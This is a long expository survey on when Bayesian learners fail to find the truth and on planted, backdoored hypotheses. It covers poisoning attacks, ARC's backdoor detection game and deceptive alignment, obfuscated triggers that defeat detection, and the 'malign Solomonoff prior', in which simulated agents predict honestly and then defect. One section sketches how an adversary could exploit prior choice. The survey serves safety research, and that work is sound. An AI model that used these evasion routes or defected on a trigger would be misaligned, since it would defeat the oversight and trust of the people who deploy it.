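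The mixture itself forecasts well, because the overfitting densities average out to something close to uniform. In *New Approaches to Bayesian Consistency*, Walker (2004) proves that under Schwartz's condition the average distance between the mixture's forecasts and the truth goes to zero. But if a learner predicted with a single heavily weighted density, about half of all future observations would fall where that density is zero.

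Walker also shows that this failure can't happen for a countable list if Schwartz's condition holds and the square roots of the prior weights have a finite sum. Barron's prior doesn't meet the second requirement, because the square roots of its group weights are proportional to 1/*N* and their sum is infinite. By Doob's theorem, giving the uniform density itself some positive weight also prevents the failure, but learning may be slow. With a weight of one in a million, it would take roughly a billion observations for the truth to reach odds of 1,000 to 1, because the overfitting weight falls only like 1/*n*.

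### Are these failures contrived?

Bariletto and Walker argue that Barron's example is not a practical concern. They point out that it is the only known failure of its kind under Schwartz's condition. They then prove that, in a broad class of models with bounded likelihood ratios, any such failure requires a coincidence between likelihood and prior. The posterior must keep returning to densities whose likelihood exceeds the true density's by a factor of about *e*^(γn), and the prior weight of those densities must be about *e*^(−γn). In Barron's example γ is ln 2, so the factors are 2ⁿ and 2⁻ⁿ. Arranging this match requires knowing the true distribution. Barron's own prior is consistent for every density in its class except the uniform one.

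Linero thinks that the famous examples have misled people into believing that inconsistency occurs only in highly contrived cases. Linero met a version of the Dirichlet failure while reviewing someone's work. The analyst did not know how much weight to give the base distribution *H*, and expressed this ignorance by putting a prior on the concentration α. The absence of repeats is evidence for a large α, which pulls the estimate towards *H*. The result depends on the tail of the prior for α:

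- With a half-normal prior, which has a light tail, the posterior converges to the truth.
- With an exponential prior, it converges to a blend of the truth and *H*. For an exponential prior with rate 1, Linero's equation gives a blend that is 32% *H*, however much data arrive.
- With a half-Cauchy prior, which has a heavy tail, it converges to *H* alone.

All three are ordinary choices, and nothing about them depends on the true distribution.

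The two papers are compatible, because Bariletto and Walker assume Schwartz's condition and Linero's Dirichlet prior violates it. Their argument is persuasive for Barron's type of overfitting, but an analyst can rely on it only after checking the condition. Linero's example shows that this check is easy to miss, because the Dirichlet prior seems broad enough: it gives positive weight to every weak neighbourhood of every distribution.

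### When no hypothesis is true

If no hypothesis on the list is close to the truth, a learner can at best find the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that the posterior settles near that hypothesis if the prior gives enough weight to hypotheses around it and the class is not too complex. For example, a learner that wrongly assumes normally distributed errors can still find the right curve through noisy data.

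Bayesian learning can fail with only two hypotheses if neither is true. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a learner that believes a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time. Each head adds two bits to the log odds for 80%, and each tail subtracts two. If the coin is actually fair, the two hypotheses are equally wrong and the log odds wander without drift. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the learner favours one hypothesis by around 200 bits, or odds of 2²⁰⁰ to 1.

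With infinitely many hypotheses, the learner may never recover. Grünwald and Langford prove this for yes-or-no classifiers in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*. Suppose one good classifier errs on 20% of examples. Infinitely many bad ones are each right on the 30% of examples that are easy and guess at random on the rest, so each errs on 35% overall. The learner turns each classifier into a hypothesis by assuming that the classifier errs at the same rate on every kind of example, which is false for the bad ones.

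Among enough random guessers, one will have been right every time. After *m* examples, a bad classifier has a perfect record with probability 2^(−0.7m), so the first perfect one appears around position 2^(0.7m) on the list. If the prior has a heavy tail, giving position *k* a weight of roughly 1/*k*, that classifier's penalty for its position is about 0.7*m* bits. The good classifier gets 20% of its answers wrong, and its penalty is the 0.722*m* bits needed to record which ones. The posterior therefore favors the lucky classifier by 0.022 bits per example, and the total margin grows without limit. Each lucky classifier soon makes a mistake on new data, but by then another one further down the list has a perfect record.

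Both the mixture and MAP prediction therefore stay at an error rate of about 35%, although 20% is possible. Grünwald and Langford also show that another learning rule, which picks the classifier with the lowest upper bound on its true error, finds the best classifier from the same data and prior.

The mixture's log-loss bound limits its error rate. Each wrong answer adds at least one bit to the mixture's loss, and its loss per example can exceed that of the best hypothesis only by an amount that goes to zero. If the best classifier errs 1% of the time, its loss is 0.081 bits per example, so the mixture's average error rate cannot stay above 8.1%. Grünwald and Langford's construction reaches about 4%.

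Grünwald and van Ommen found similar behaviour in linear regression, one of the most common models in statistics. Their simulation tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, it set all 50 input variables and the outcome to zero. On tails, it generated an ordinary point, whose outcome depended on four of the variables plus random noise. The learner considered models using the first *p* variables, for every *p* from 0 to 50, and all of them assumed the same amount of noise at every point.

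The learner gave most of its weight to models with far too many variables, even though the zero points lie exactly on the true regression line and should have helped. Its predictions were poor and overconfident. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and it needed even more data with 100 variables. When the noise really was the same everywhere, the learner did very well with either number of variables. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many variables, but they base this on simulations and do not prove it.

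They call the cause "hypercompression". An average of several bad models can have a shape that no single model on the list has, and a lower log loss than the best single model. Bayes' rule rewards low log loss, so it shifts weight to the bad models. The mixture then assigns good probabilities as measured by log loss but estimates the average outcome poorly.

Their remedy is to update more cautiously by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

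$$w_\eta(i\mid x_{1:n})\ \propto\ w(i)\,p_i(x_{1:n})^{\eta}$$

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the weights never change. The SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the data in order and computes the expected loss of predicting each next point with a single hypothesis drawn at random according to the current weights. It then picks the η with the lowest total loss. This penalizes weights whose hypotheses predict well only when averaged together. In one experiment the chosen value was about 0.4, and SafeBayes predicted far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and almost as well when it was right. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian methods did not work.

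In the classification example, even η = 0.9 would be enough. It reduces the good classifier's penalty to 0.65 bits per example, while the lucky classifier's penalty for its position stays at 0.7. But lowering η slows learning. At η = 0.4, the regularly erring rival with a head start of 2¹⁰⁰ takes about 1,900 observations to remove instead of 762. Lowering η also doesn't help against a planted hypothesis whose trigger never appears, because its likelihood ratio is one, and one raised to any power is still one.

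### Which failures could an adversary exploit?

None of these papers considers an adversary who shapes the prior, so applying them to one is a matter of interpretation. The Dirichlet example looks the most useful to an attacker, because it requires no knowledge of the true distribution. The attacker needs only a feature that the data always have and to which the honest hypotheses assign low probability, such as values that never repeat. *H* can otherwise be almost anything. Operators would soon notice bad forecasts if *H* were always wrong, so a careful attacker would choose an *H* that is accurate in ordinary conditions and harmful when a trigger appears. After 29 observations, its lead over the Dirichlet process would exceed 2¹⁰⁰.

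Barron's construction requires an attacker who knows the true distribution. Bariletto and Walker reasonably dismiss this concern for an honest statistician, but a company that supplies both the training data and the model might know the distribution very well. The attack would mainly threaten learners that act on a single hypothesis. The swings in Diaconis and Freedman's example seem less useful to an attacker, who cannot choose when they happen without controlling the data.

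The regression experiments suggest an attack that leaves the prior unchanged. If the model's assumption about noise is wrong, an attacker could add many easy examples with correct answers. A search for false or harmful records would not flag these examples, because they are all true.

If the designer can keep the true hypothesis on a countable list with positive weight, every attack on the prior described here fails, at least for independent data. An attacker would therefore do better to remove the truth from the list, or replace it with approximations that each have a fatal flaw, than to keep adding harmful hypotheses.

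## How does the hypothesis class change the data required?

A larger hypothesis class slows learning because the true hypothesis usually starts with less prior weight and more wrong hypotheses can fit the data by luck. Schwartz's condition guarantees that the posterior eventually settles near the truth, but gives no rate. Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart (2000) and Shen and Wasserman (2001) showed how to calculate the rate from the prior weight near the truth and the size of the class.

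### The two quantities that set the rate

The theorem applies to independent observations and measures how far apart two hypotheses are by their Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q)=\sqrt{\sum_x\big(\sqrt{p(x)}-\sqrt{q(x)}\big)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and √2 for two that never produce the same observation. A ball of radius ε contains every hypothesis within distance ε of its centre. Let *N(ε)* be the smallest number of such balls that cover the class. The logarithm of *N(ε)* is the metric entropy, which measures how many distinguishable hypotheses the class contains at resolution ε.

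Kleijn and Zhao (2017), in *Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate*, state the 2000 theorem. Let $\varepsilon_n$ shrink to zero slowly enough that $n\varepsilon_n^2$ still grows without limit. Suppose that for some constant *C* and all large *n*,

$$\ln N(\varepsilon_n)\le n\varepsilon_n^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pi\big(p:\mathrm{KL}(p^*,p)<\varepsilon_n^2,\ V(p^*,p)<\varepsilon_n^2\big)\ge e^{-Cn\varepsilon_n^2}$$

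where Π is prior weight and *V* is the average squared log-likelihood ratio. Then the posterior weight of all hypotheses farther than $M\varepsilon_n$ from the truth tends to zero, for a large enough constant *M*. The entropy condition may ignore part of the class if that part has prior weight of at most $e^{-(C+4)n\varepsilon_n^2}$.

For a finite class of *N* equally weighted hypotheses that includes the truth, both conditions are easy to check. At most *N* balls cover the class, and the truth alone has prior weight 1/*N*. Both inequalities therefore hold, with *C* = 1, once $n\varepsilon_n^2$ reaches ln *N*, which gives

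$$\varepsilon_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Strictly, the theorem needs *N* to grow with *n* here, but a direct calculation gives a similar answer for a fixed list. The expected square root of a wrong hypothesis's likelihood ratio to the truth shrinks by a factor of 1 − *H*²/2 with each observation. If *R* is the posterior odds of all hypotheses at distance ε or more, taken together, against the truth, then

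$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{R}\,\big]\le N e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$$

With *N* = 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, about 152/ε² observations are enough to make the odds at least 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth, with 95% probability. For ε = 0.1, that is about 15,000 observations. Squaring the number of hypotheses, to 2²⁰⁰, raises the number of observations to about 29,000.

Infinite classes can require much more data. If *k* numbers describe each hypothesis, halving the radius typically multiplies the number of balls by about 2ᵏ, so the entropy grows only like *k* ln(1/ε). Reducing the error tenfold then takes a little more than 100 times as much data. In a richer class whose entropy grows like 1/ε, the same improvement takes 1,000 times as much.

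Later work relaxed both conditions. Xing's *Convergence Rates of Nonparametric Posterior Distributions* (2008) replaces the number of balls with the sum of their prior weights, each raised to a power α below 1. With α = ½, a million balls that equally share a millionth of the prior weight count as one ball. A designer can therefore use a very large class if most of it gets little weight. Kleijn and Zhao show that a mild extra condition on the class removes the need for the requirement on *V*. They give a family of heavy-tailed distributions for which no prior could meet the original requirement at every possible truth.

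### Why a rare trigger counts as a small error

These theorems bound an average distance, which is a weakness when errors are rare but harmful. Suppose each observation is an input with its correct answer, and a planted hypothesis matches the truth except on inputs of total probability *p*, where it gives the correct answer zero probability. Its squared Hellinger distance from the truth is then 2*p*.

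Once *p* falls below a constant multiple of the squared rate, the planted hypothesis counts as close to the truth, and the theorem doesn't limit its weight. After 15,000 observations in the finite example, this applies to every planted hypothesis that defects on fewer than one input in 200. The posterior can therefore contract quickly while planted hypotheses hold nearly all the weight.

More data shrink the ball, but by the same calculation, excluding a hypothesis with a one-in-a-million trigger takes about 76 million observations. That exceeds the three million needed for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, because the learner must rule out up to 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, which may all have different triggers. If the trigger never appears in training, the distance between the two hypotheses is zero and the theorem cannot separate them.

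*Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) describes a similar gap in current AI training methods, which are good at improving average performance on inputs like those in training but give no good guarantee about the worst case.

### VC dimension

For yes-or-no answers, the standard measure of a class's size is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class "shatters" a set of inputs if, for every pattern of answers on that set, some hypothesis in the class gives that pattern. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. For example, rules of the form "yes above *c*, no below it" can give either answer on one number. On two numbers, they can never give yes for the smaller and no for the larger, so their VC dimension is 1.

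Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives the standard bounds on learning from correctly labelled examples. For a hypothesis class of VC dimension *d*, bringing the error rate below ε takes at least on the order of *d*/ε examples in the worst case, and about ln(1/ε) times as many are enough. The error rate is again an average over inputs, so a hypothesis that defects on less than ε of them meets the target.

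The dimension *d* also limits how many planted behaviours can vary independently. If a class contains a hypothesis for every combination of defecting or not defecting at *k* triggers, then it shatters those *k* inputs, so *k* is at most *d*.

A small VC dimension does not limit the number of inputs on which a defection could occur. Christiano and colleagues use a class with one function for each input, which returns 1 on that input and 0 on all others. Add the function that always returns 0, and let it be the truth. Every other function is then a planted hypothesis with its own trigger. With 128-bit inputs there are 2¹²⁸ planted hypotheses, but the VC dimension is only 1 because no function returns 1 on two different inputs.

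### Spare capacity for planted behaviour

A hypothesis class with a large VC dimension may need all of its capacity to represent the truth, or may have plenty to spare. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) used this distinction to build an early general theory of when poisoned data can plant a behaviour. Their attacker takes ordinary examples, adds a mark that shouldn't change the answer, and gives them the wrong label. For instance, it might add an invisible character to spam emails and label them "not spam". The learner then picks a classifier that makes as few errors as possible on the clean and poisoned data together.

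Manoj and Blum define the memorization capacity of a class as the largest number *k* of separate sets of inputs that meet the following condition. For every way of assigning one answer to each set, some classifier gives those answers and still agrees with the truth on ordinary data with probability one. This capacity is never more than the VC dimension. It depends on the truth and the data as well as the class:

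| Class and data | Memorization capacity |
| --- | --- |
| Linear classifiers with 1,000 features, data confined to a 50-dimensional subspace | At least 950 |
| Linear classifiers, data spread over the whole of a convex region that contains all permitted inputs | 0 |
| Rules on an interval that may switch answer 104 times, where the truth switches 4 times | At least 50 |

In the linear case with unused dimensions, the attacker can put a mark in a direction that never appears in ordinary data. With enough spare dimensions, even a random direction works, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data. The interval rules have spare capacity even though the data cover the whole interval. Two extra switches are enough to change the answer at a single point, which has probability zero.

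An attack is possible exactly when the class has capacity for at least one set of marked inputs. Manoj and Blum's proof requires a number of poisoned examples that grows with the VC dimension but not with the amount of clean data. Experiments by Souly and colleagues are consistent with the result on clean data, but suggest that the dependence on VC dimension is too pessimistic, because 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size.

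Zero capacity is weaker protection than it sounds. The definition counts only classifiers that match the true labels with probability one, so it excludes a classifier that errs on one ordinary input in a billion. Unlimited clean data would eliminate that classifier, but a realistic amount might not.

Manoj and Blum also offer a defence for a learner who knows which marks an attacker could use. The learner looks for a classifier that stays correct under every such mark. If none fits the training data well, the data are probably corrupt. In their tests on handwritten digits, the training error of classifiers trained this way rose with the share of poisoned examples.

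### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

In 2024, Christiano and colleagues moved the defence from when a model is trained to when it is used. In their backdoor game, an attacker may alter a function on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives, with equal probability, either the original function and a random input or the altered function and its trigger, and has to tell which. The defender can inspect the function and run it on random inputs, but has no other source of correct answers.

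With unlimited computing power, the defender can win with probability 1 minus a constant times *d*ε, where *d* is the VC dimension. This guarantee is optimal up to the constant, except that guessing already wins with probability one-half. Detection is therefore reliable when ε is far below 1/*d*.

The defender can win by relearning the function from small samples. The defender runs the received function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learns a new function from the outputs, and evaluates it on the suspicious input. More than 80% of such samples contain no altered input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and flags the suspicious input if most of the new functions give a different output there from the received function. With *d* = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof gives a winning probability of about 98.5%.

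When ε is around 1/*d*, the samples are too small for learning. The attacker can use *d* equally likely inputs that the class shatters and change the answer on one of them. The answers on the other inputs give no information about what the changed answer should have been.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a version with a prior. Each hypothesis *h* receives a weight proportional to

$$w(h)\,e^{-mD(h)}$$

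where *w(h)* is its prior weight, *D(h)* is the fraction of inputs on which it disagrees with the received function, and *m* controls how strongly disagreement counts. The defender draws one hypothesis according to these weights and flags the input if the two answers differ. An alteration to a fraction ε of inputs can change any weight by a factor of at most e²ᵐᵋ, so the attacker gains little from choosing the alteration carefully.

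The bounds imply that if the original function has prior weight *w*, setting *m* = 1/(2ε) keeps the chance of failure below about 5.4 ε ln(1/*w*). For *w* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and ε = 10⁻⁶, this limit is 0.04%. Here ln(1/*w*), which also limits the mixture's total error, replaces the VC dimension.

Both strategies rely on the trigger being chosen at random after the attacker has fixed the original function. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, the defender might do no better than guessing, even in a class with VC dimension 1. This is a serious limitation for the application that motivated the work, an AI system that behaves well in training and defects when it recognises an opportunity, because such a system's trigger depends on its own reasoning.

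*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion essay from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers how far the backdoor results apply to deceptive alignment. A neural network's VC dimension, *d*, is similar to its number of parameters. If the number of training examples is also similar, a network that defects on much more than 1/*d* of inputs will do so repeatedly in training, which should remove the behaviour. Defections that survive training are therefore likely to be rare enough for detection to be possible in principle. However, ARC doubts that relearning would work in practice, because a newly trained network could develop the same deceptive behaviour for the same reasons. This objection seems decisive unless the defender can change what led the network to develop the behaviour.

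### Possible detection and efficient detection

The general strategy for the backdoor game can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that every class with an efficient learning algorithm has an efficient defence, but some classes with a moderate VC dimension do not. Their counterexample is polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks.

The construction uses a pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its key, and an obfuscator, which scrambles programs so that two with identical behaviour are indistinguishable. The attacker starts with an obfuscated pseudorandom function. After learning the trigger, the attacker makes a modified key that works on every input except the trigger, hard-codes the wrong answer for it, and obfuscates the result. The two functions differ on a single input, which is far below the VC threshold,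 but no efficient defender can do noticeably better than random guessing.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, but trained networks are already hard to interpret, so a less precise form of obfuscation is a reasonable concern. The defender may also have useful information. In the construction, anyone with the original key could easily find the trigger, and developers of a real network can observe its entire training.

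Detection can also be easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose inputs are uniformly random, each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and the attacker may change answers on at most 2⁻⁴⁰ of inputs. A change this small is possible only if the trigger reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more in the original tree or the altered one. A random input reaches such a leaf in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time. The defender can therefore flag every input that reaches depth 20 and win at least 99.9% of the time, without running the tree on any other input.

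This defence examines how the function produced its answer, so it doesn't depend on learning a clean replacement. Christiano and colleagues consider such "mechanistic" defences more promising for deceptive AI systems, but they have few examples of them.

In October 2026, Kaneko showed that an attacker who can only poison labels cannot exploit the cryptographic gap. If the rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, and those examples come from the same distribution on which the attack must work, then the training procedure must have learned the rule from those labels. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. Label poisoning therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

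Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's recovery rose together. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. This result does not contradict the circuit construction, because the attacker there writes the function directly.

Kaneko's defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. This is a demanding requirement, though it may be realistic after an incident or once testers have found some triggers. The defence gives no way to find the first trigger, so it doesn't help a learner whose data contain none.

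### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A learner that can ask a trusted human for the right action can avoid catastrophe without eliminating every planted hypothesis, as long as it asks before one of them leads it into a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this is possible with few queries. At each step the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, whose policy belongs to a known class. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the learner never observes. The learner tries to keep the product of these probabilities close to the mentor's.

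The main assumption, "local generalization", is that advice transfers between similar inputs. If *x* and *x′* are a distance *r* apart, taking the mentor's action for *x′* at *x* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *Lr*, for some constant *L*.

This assumption is not enough if the class of policies is too rich. Plaut and colleagues divide the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, *L* = 1, and the learner takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong action carries only a 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe on average, but over the whole run the learner has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor would certainly avoid it. The VC dimension of the class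 grows with the number of sections.

With a finite VC dimension, success is possible if the inputs are also "smooth", meaning that no set of inputs appears more than 1/σ times as often as it would under some fixed baseline distribution. If σ is 0.01, an adversary can make a trigger that is one-in-a-million under the baseline appear at most once in 10,000 steps on average. If the adversary can choose inputs freely, the theorem instead requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right.

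The algorithm keeps weights on the policies and updates them using occasional random queries to the mentor. It takes the action its chosen policy recommends only if the mentor has chosen the same action for a sufficiently similar input. Otherwise, it queries the mentor. The dimension of the class limits how often the algorithm disagrees with the mentor, and the similarity check limits the harm from each disagreement. A planted policy can therefore cause only actions that the mentor has already chosen for similar inputs.

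Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, generalize the method and reduce the number of queries, but their safety bound is slightly weaker. If each input consists of *n* numbers, the bounds on the share of steps with a query and on the total added risk both shrink in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2n+2)) over *T* steps. The risk bound also has a factor that grows with the dimension of the class and with ln *T*. The table leaves out that factor and all constants.

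| Numbers describing an input | Factor at a million steps | Factor at a trillion steps | Steps to bring the factor to 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 10⁸ |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

The guarantee is therefore useful only when a few numbers capture everything relevant about a situation. Plaut and colleagues suggest that existing data could greatly reduce the number of queries, since their learner starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking.

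The 2025 paper also covers environments where actions have permanent effects and the learner can't start over. Without help, the learner may have no way to do well. For example, if one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, it cannot tell which is which. If the learner can query a mentor and the transfer assumption also covers the effects of actions, then in the limit its average reward is at least the mentor's, and the rate at which it queries the mentor falls to zero.

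Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that without the transfer assumption, catastrophe is unavoidable in the worst case, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension, because a single mistake may be fatal. The assumption is plausible for many physical quantities. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray usually carries about the same risk as a 3.1 mm one. It is much less plausible for passwords, where changing one character can completely change the outcome, so the learner would need a measure of similarity that places passwords differing by one character far apart. The algorithm relies on computing such distances perfectly. The 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still a major open problem.

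## How much prior weight could planted hypotheses have?

Many of the data estimates so far assume that planted hypotheses start with 2¹⁰⁰ times the truth's prior weight, which is a guess. If the truth instead started with 2¹⁰⁰ times their weight, planted hypotheses would hold almost no weight even if their triggers never appeared in the data. Researchers have argued since 2016 about which has more prior weight, mostly for the Solomonoff prior, which favors shorter programs.

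### From bits to odds

If a planted hypothesis imitates the truth perfectly, data don't change the odds between them. Its eventual share of belief therefore depends on the ratio of its prior weight to the truth's, not on either weight alone. Suppose the truth has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and planted hypotheses have 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰ in total. Once ordinary data have driven out the hypotheses that err regularly, the truth holds 99.9% of the weight. If the truth instead has 2⁻¹⁰ and the planted hypotheses have 2⁻⁵, the truth ends up with only 3%, even though its prior weight is far larger than in the first case.

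*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines the Solomonoff prior by the program-length weights 2⁻ᴷ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a gap of *k* bits between two programs changes their prior odds by a factor of 2ᵏ.

| Bits by which the truth is longer | Odds for the planted hypothesis | Truth's share of their combined weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 in 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 1 in 1,025 |
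| 30 | 1.1 billion to 1 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ to 1 | 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A twelve-letter word in a text file takes up about a hundred bits, so small differences between programs can decide the outcome. The ratio also matters for a learner that can ask for help, because the number of requests may grow in proportion to it.

### How a short program could contain an adversary

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the Solomonoff prior gives much of its weight to programs that simulate agents who want to influence whoever uses the prior. Mark Xu sets out the argument step by step in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

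The argument depends on the prior penalizing a program's length but not its running time. To predict what a person will type next, a program could simulate that person, the whole Earth, or the entire universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe takes by far the longest, but it may need the shortest program, because the universe probably began in a simpler state than the Earth is in now. The program must also specify where in the universe to find the keyboard, which may take many bits. A program could instead simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and copy their output. If that universe is simple enough, this program could be the shortest.

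Xu compares this to an invented programming language, python^10, in which the programmer must type every character ten times. Python has a command, `exec`, that runs quoted text as ordinary code. For almost any task, the shortest python^10 program is therefore `exec`, with each character repeated ten times, followed by a normal Python program in quotation marks. If python^10 had safety features that Python lacked, these programs would bypass them.

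A simple universe could contain agents. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The shortest known program for it takes 6 bytes in one language, of which Xu counts about 4 as real information. A starting pattern on an 8-by-8 grid adds 8 bytes, and a rule for reading the output, such as "print this cell every so many steps", adds perhaps 2. Xu rounds the total up to 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The estimate for the starting pattern is the weakest because it assumes that 64 bits are enough to produce intelligent life.

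Agents who evolve in such a universe might discover how simple its laws are. They could infer that their universe contributes to the Solomonoff prior and work out which places a short program would likely read from. If they wanted to influence other universes, they could write accurate predictions in those places until an important decision came up, then write a false prediction.

The agents would also have an advantage in choosing what to predict. Different programming languages give different versions of the prior, and the agents only need to care about users whose version gives the agents' universe a large weight. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use such a version. If one decision in 1,000 is important enough to influence, the agents can concentrate on one case in 10⁹ to 10¹². This saves them 30 to 40 bits compared with a program that has to cover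 every case. Participants in the debate call this saving the "anthropic update".

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and later defects need not be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because the agents themselves decide to defect and the program contains no instruction to do so. Unlike other planted hypotheses, the program therefore needs no bits to specify a trigger, since the agents can work out a good moment to defect from what they know.

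Rival civilizations might also cancel out each other's influence, but weight falls exponentially with length, so the simplest civilization may outweigh all the others. Xu adds that 100 equally matched civilizations could each act with 1% probability and still gain on average.

Xu also estimates that the data behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information, far more than the 10 to 1,000 bytes for the agents' universe. The odds depend only on the difference in length between the two programs, and the honest program has to account for the same data, so the amount of data matters less than this comparison suggests.

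### Estimates of the difference

In 2022 Charlie Steiner tried to estimate that difference, expecting to find that the prior was safe. A person who receives ten million bits a second through the senses for 80 years accumulates about 10¹⁶ bits to explain. Listing the states of the Earth's 10⁵¹ or so electrons would take far more bits than that, so an honest program can be shorter if it simulates the whole universe and then points to the observer. Specifying the laws of physics might take a few hundred bits, and specifying the design of a simple computer might take under a few thousand. Pointing to the observer probably takes the most bits, because the program has to single out one computer among all those with the same design, including those in other branches of a quantum universe.

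The agents need a pointer too, but theirs only has to pick out someone who uses the Solomonoff prior. If this happens only once in the history of our universe, a description of the universe is nearly enough to identify the user, and Steiner concludes that the agents' program is shorter. If every similar observer uses the prior, the agents' pointer is as long as the honest one and their advantage disappears, unless the user stands out, for example as the first person ever to use the prior for a crucial decision.

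The size of the saving is very uncertain. A commenter pointed out that the observable universe contains about 10¹⁸⁵ of the smallest physically meaningful volumes, so about 615 bits can specify a place in it, and roughly 200 more can specify a time. Steiner replied that the pointer must also specify a quantum branch, which could take more than a hundred million bits. The agents' saving could therefore range from a few hundred bits to more than a hundred million. Steiner still regards the result as a curiosity, because nobody can compute the Solomonoff prior.

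### What the agents would have to compute and know

nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, questions whether simulated agents could out-compute the predictor that contains them. No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, and the agents live inside a program. Steiner suggests that they could simulate a user's universe only until somebody first consults the prior. To continue past that point, they could prepare a different continuation for each possible answer, at a cost of one bit for each bit of the answer. The honest program can't compute those answers either, so it pays the same price.

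The agents may have better uses for their computing power. Xu replies that most of the computation needed to study other universes doesn't grow with the number of targets, so the agents could spread it over a great many.

A realistic learner can't run a program that simulates a universe. In the comments on Xu's essay, Christiano agrees that the argument is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases, since designers should avoid being so much weaker than the agents inside their prior anyway. Vanessa Kosoy, who studies the mathematics of learning and alignment, is less reassured, because a learner could be influenced by such agents without simulating them, by reasoning about what they would probably do.

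Michael Cohen raises a different problem in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, which is that the agents can't see which part of their world the program prints. In his example, the printing rule has 80 instructions with three options each. The agents therefore face 3⁸⁰ equally likely rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and they can't guess better by being more intelligent.

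Christiano answers that the agents could write the same message in many places at once, so they don't have to find the one correct rule. For example, they could arrange star-sized clumps of matter, control the most energetic events in the universe and build a quadrillion cameras. The honest program also needs a printing rule, and one that reads a particular camera on Earth is no simpler than many of the rules the agents could exploit. Christiano concedes that the camera has the advantage of appearing earlier in history, but considers this minor. The reply seems enough to show that the agents could have some influence. How much depends on the share of short printing rules they could reach, which neither side calculates.

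### Cohen and Hutter's shorter alternative

According to Christiano, the agents would choose important worlds that they could exploit and broadcast data from them. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) propose a competing program that samples from the same set of worlds directly. It would get the same saving from concentrating on important cases, but it would contain no agents who could later insert a false prediction.

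Cohen and Hutter think that this program is much shorter than the agents' program. Intelligence alone would not lead agents to broadcast data from other worlds. They would also have to be willing to give up a lot for a very abstract benefit, without ever finding out whether the scheme had worked. Both programs must specify where in the chosen world the data come from, so the agents' program saves no length there. Cohen and Hutter add that if the agents' program were the shortest explanation, we ought to believe that similar beings have supplied all our observations.

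The dispute is over whether it takes fewer bits to define "important and exploitable" directly or to simulate a universe in which agents work it out. A direct definition seems hard to write, because it has to pick out important decisions in every kind of world. But specifying agents with the right motives also adds bits to the simulation, about 7 if one civilization in 100 would attempt the scheme and about 10 if one in 1,000 would.

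Cohen and Hutter make a good case that their alternative belongs in the comparison, but they don't calculate how many bits shorter its program is than the agents', which matters as much as whether it is shorter. If the difference were only 10 bits, the agents would still have about a thousandth as much weight, and more if many different civilizations contributed. Cohen and Hutter also note that Christiano considers the argument possibly correct rather than likely correct for the advanced AI systems that people will actually build.

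### Simulations and bridge rules

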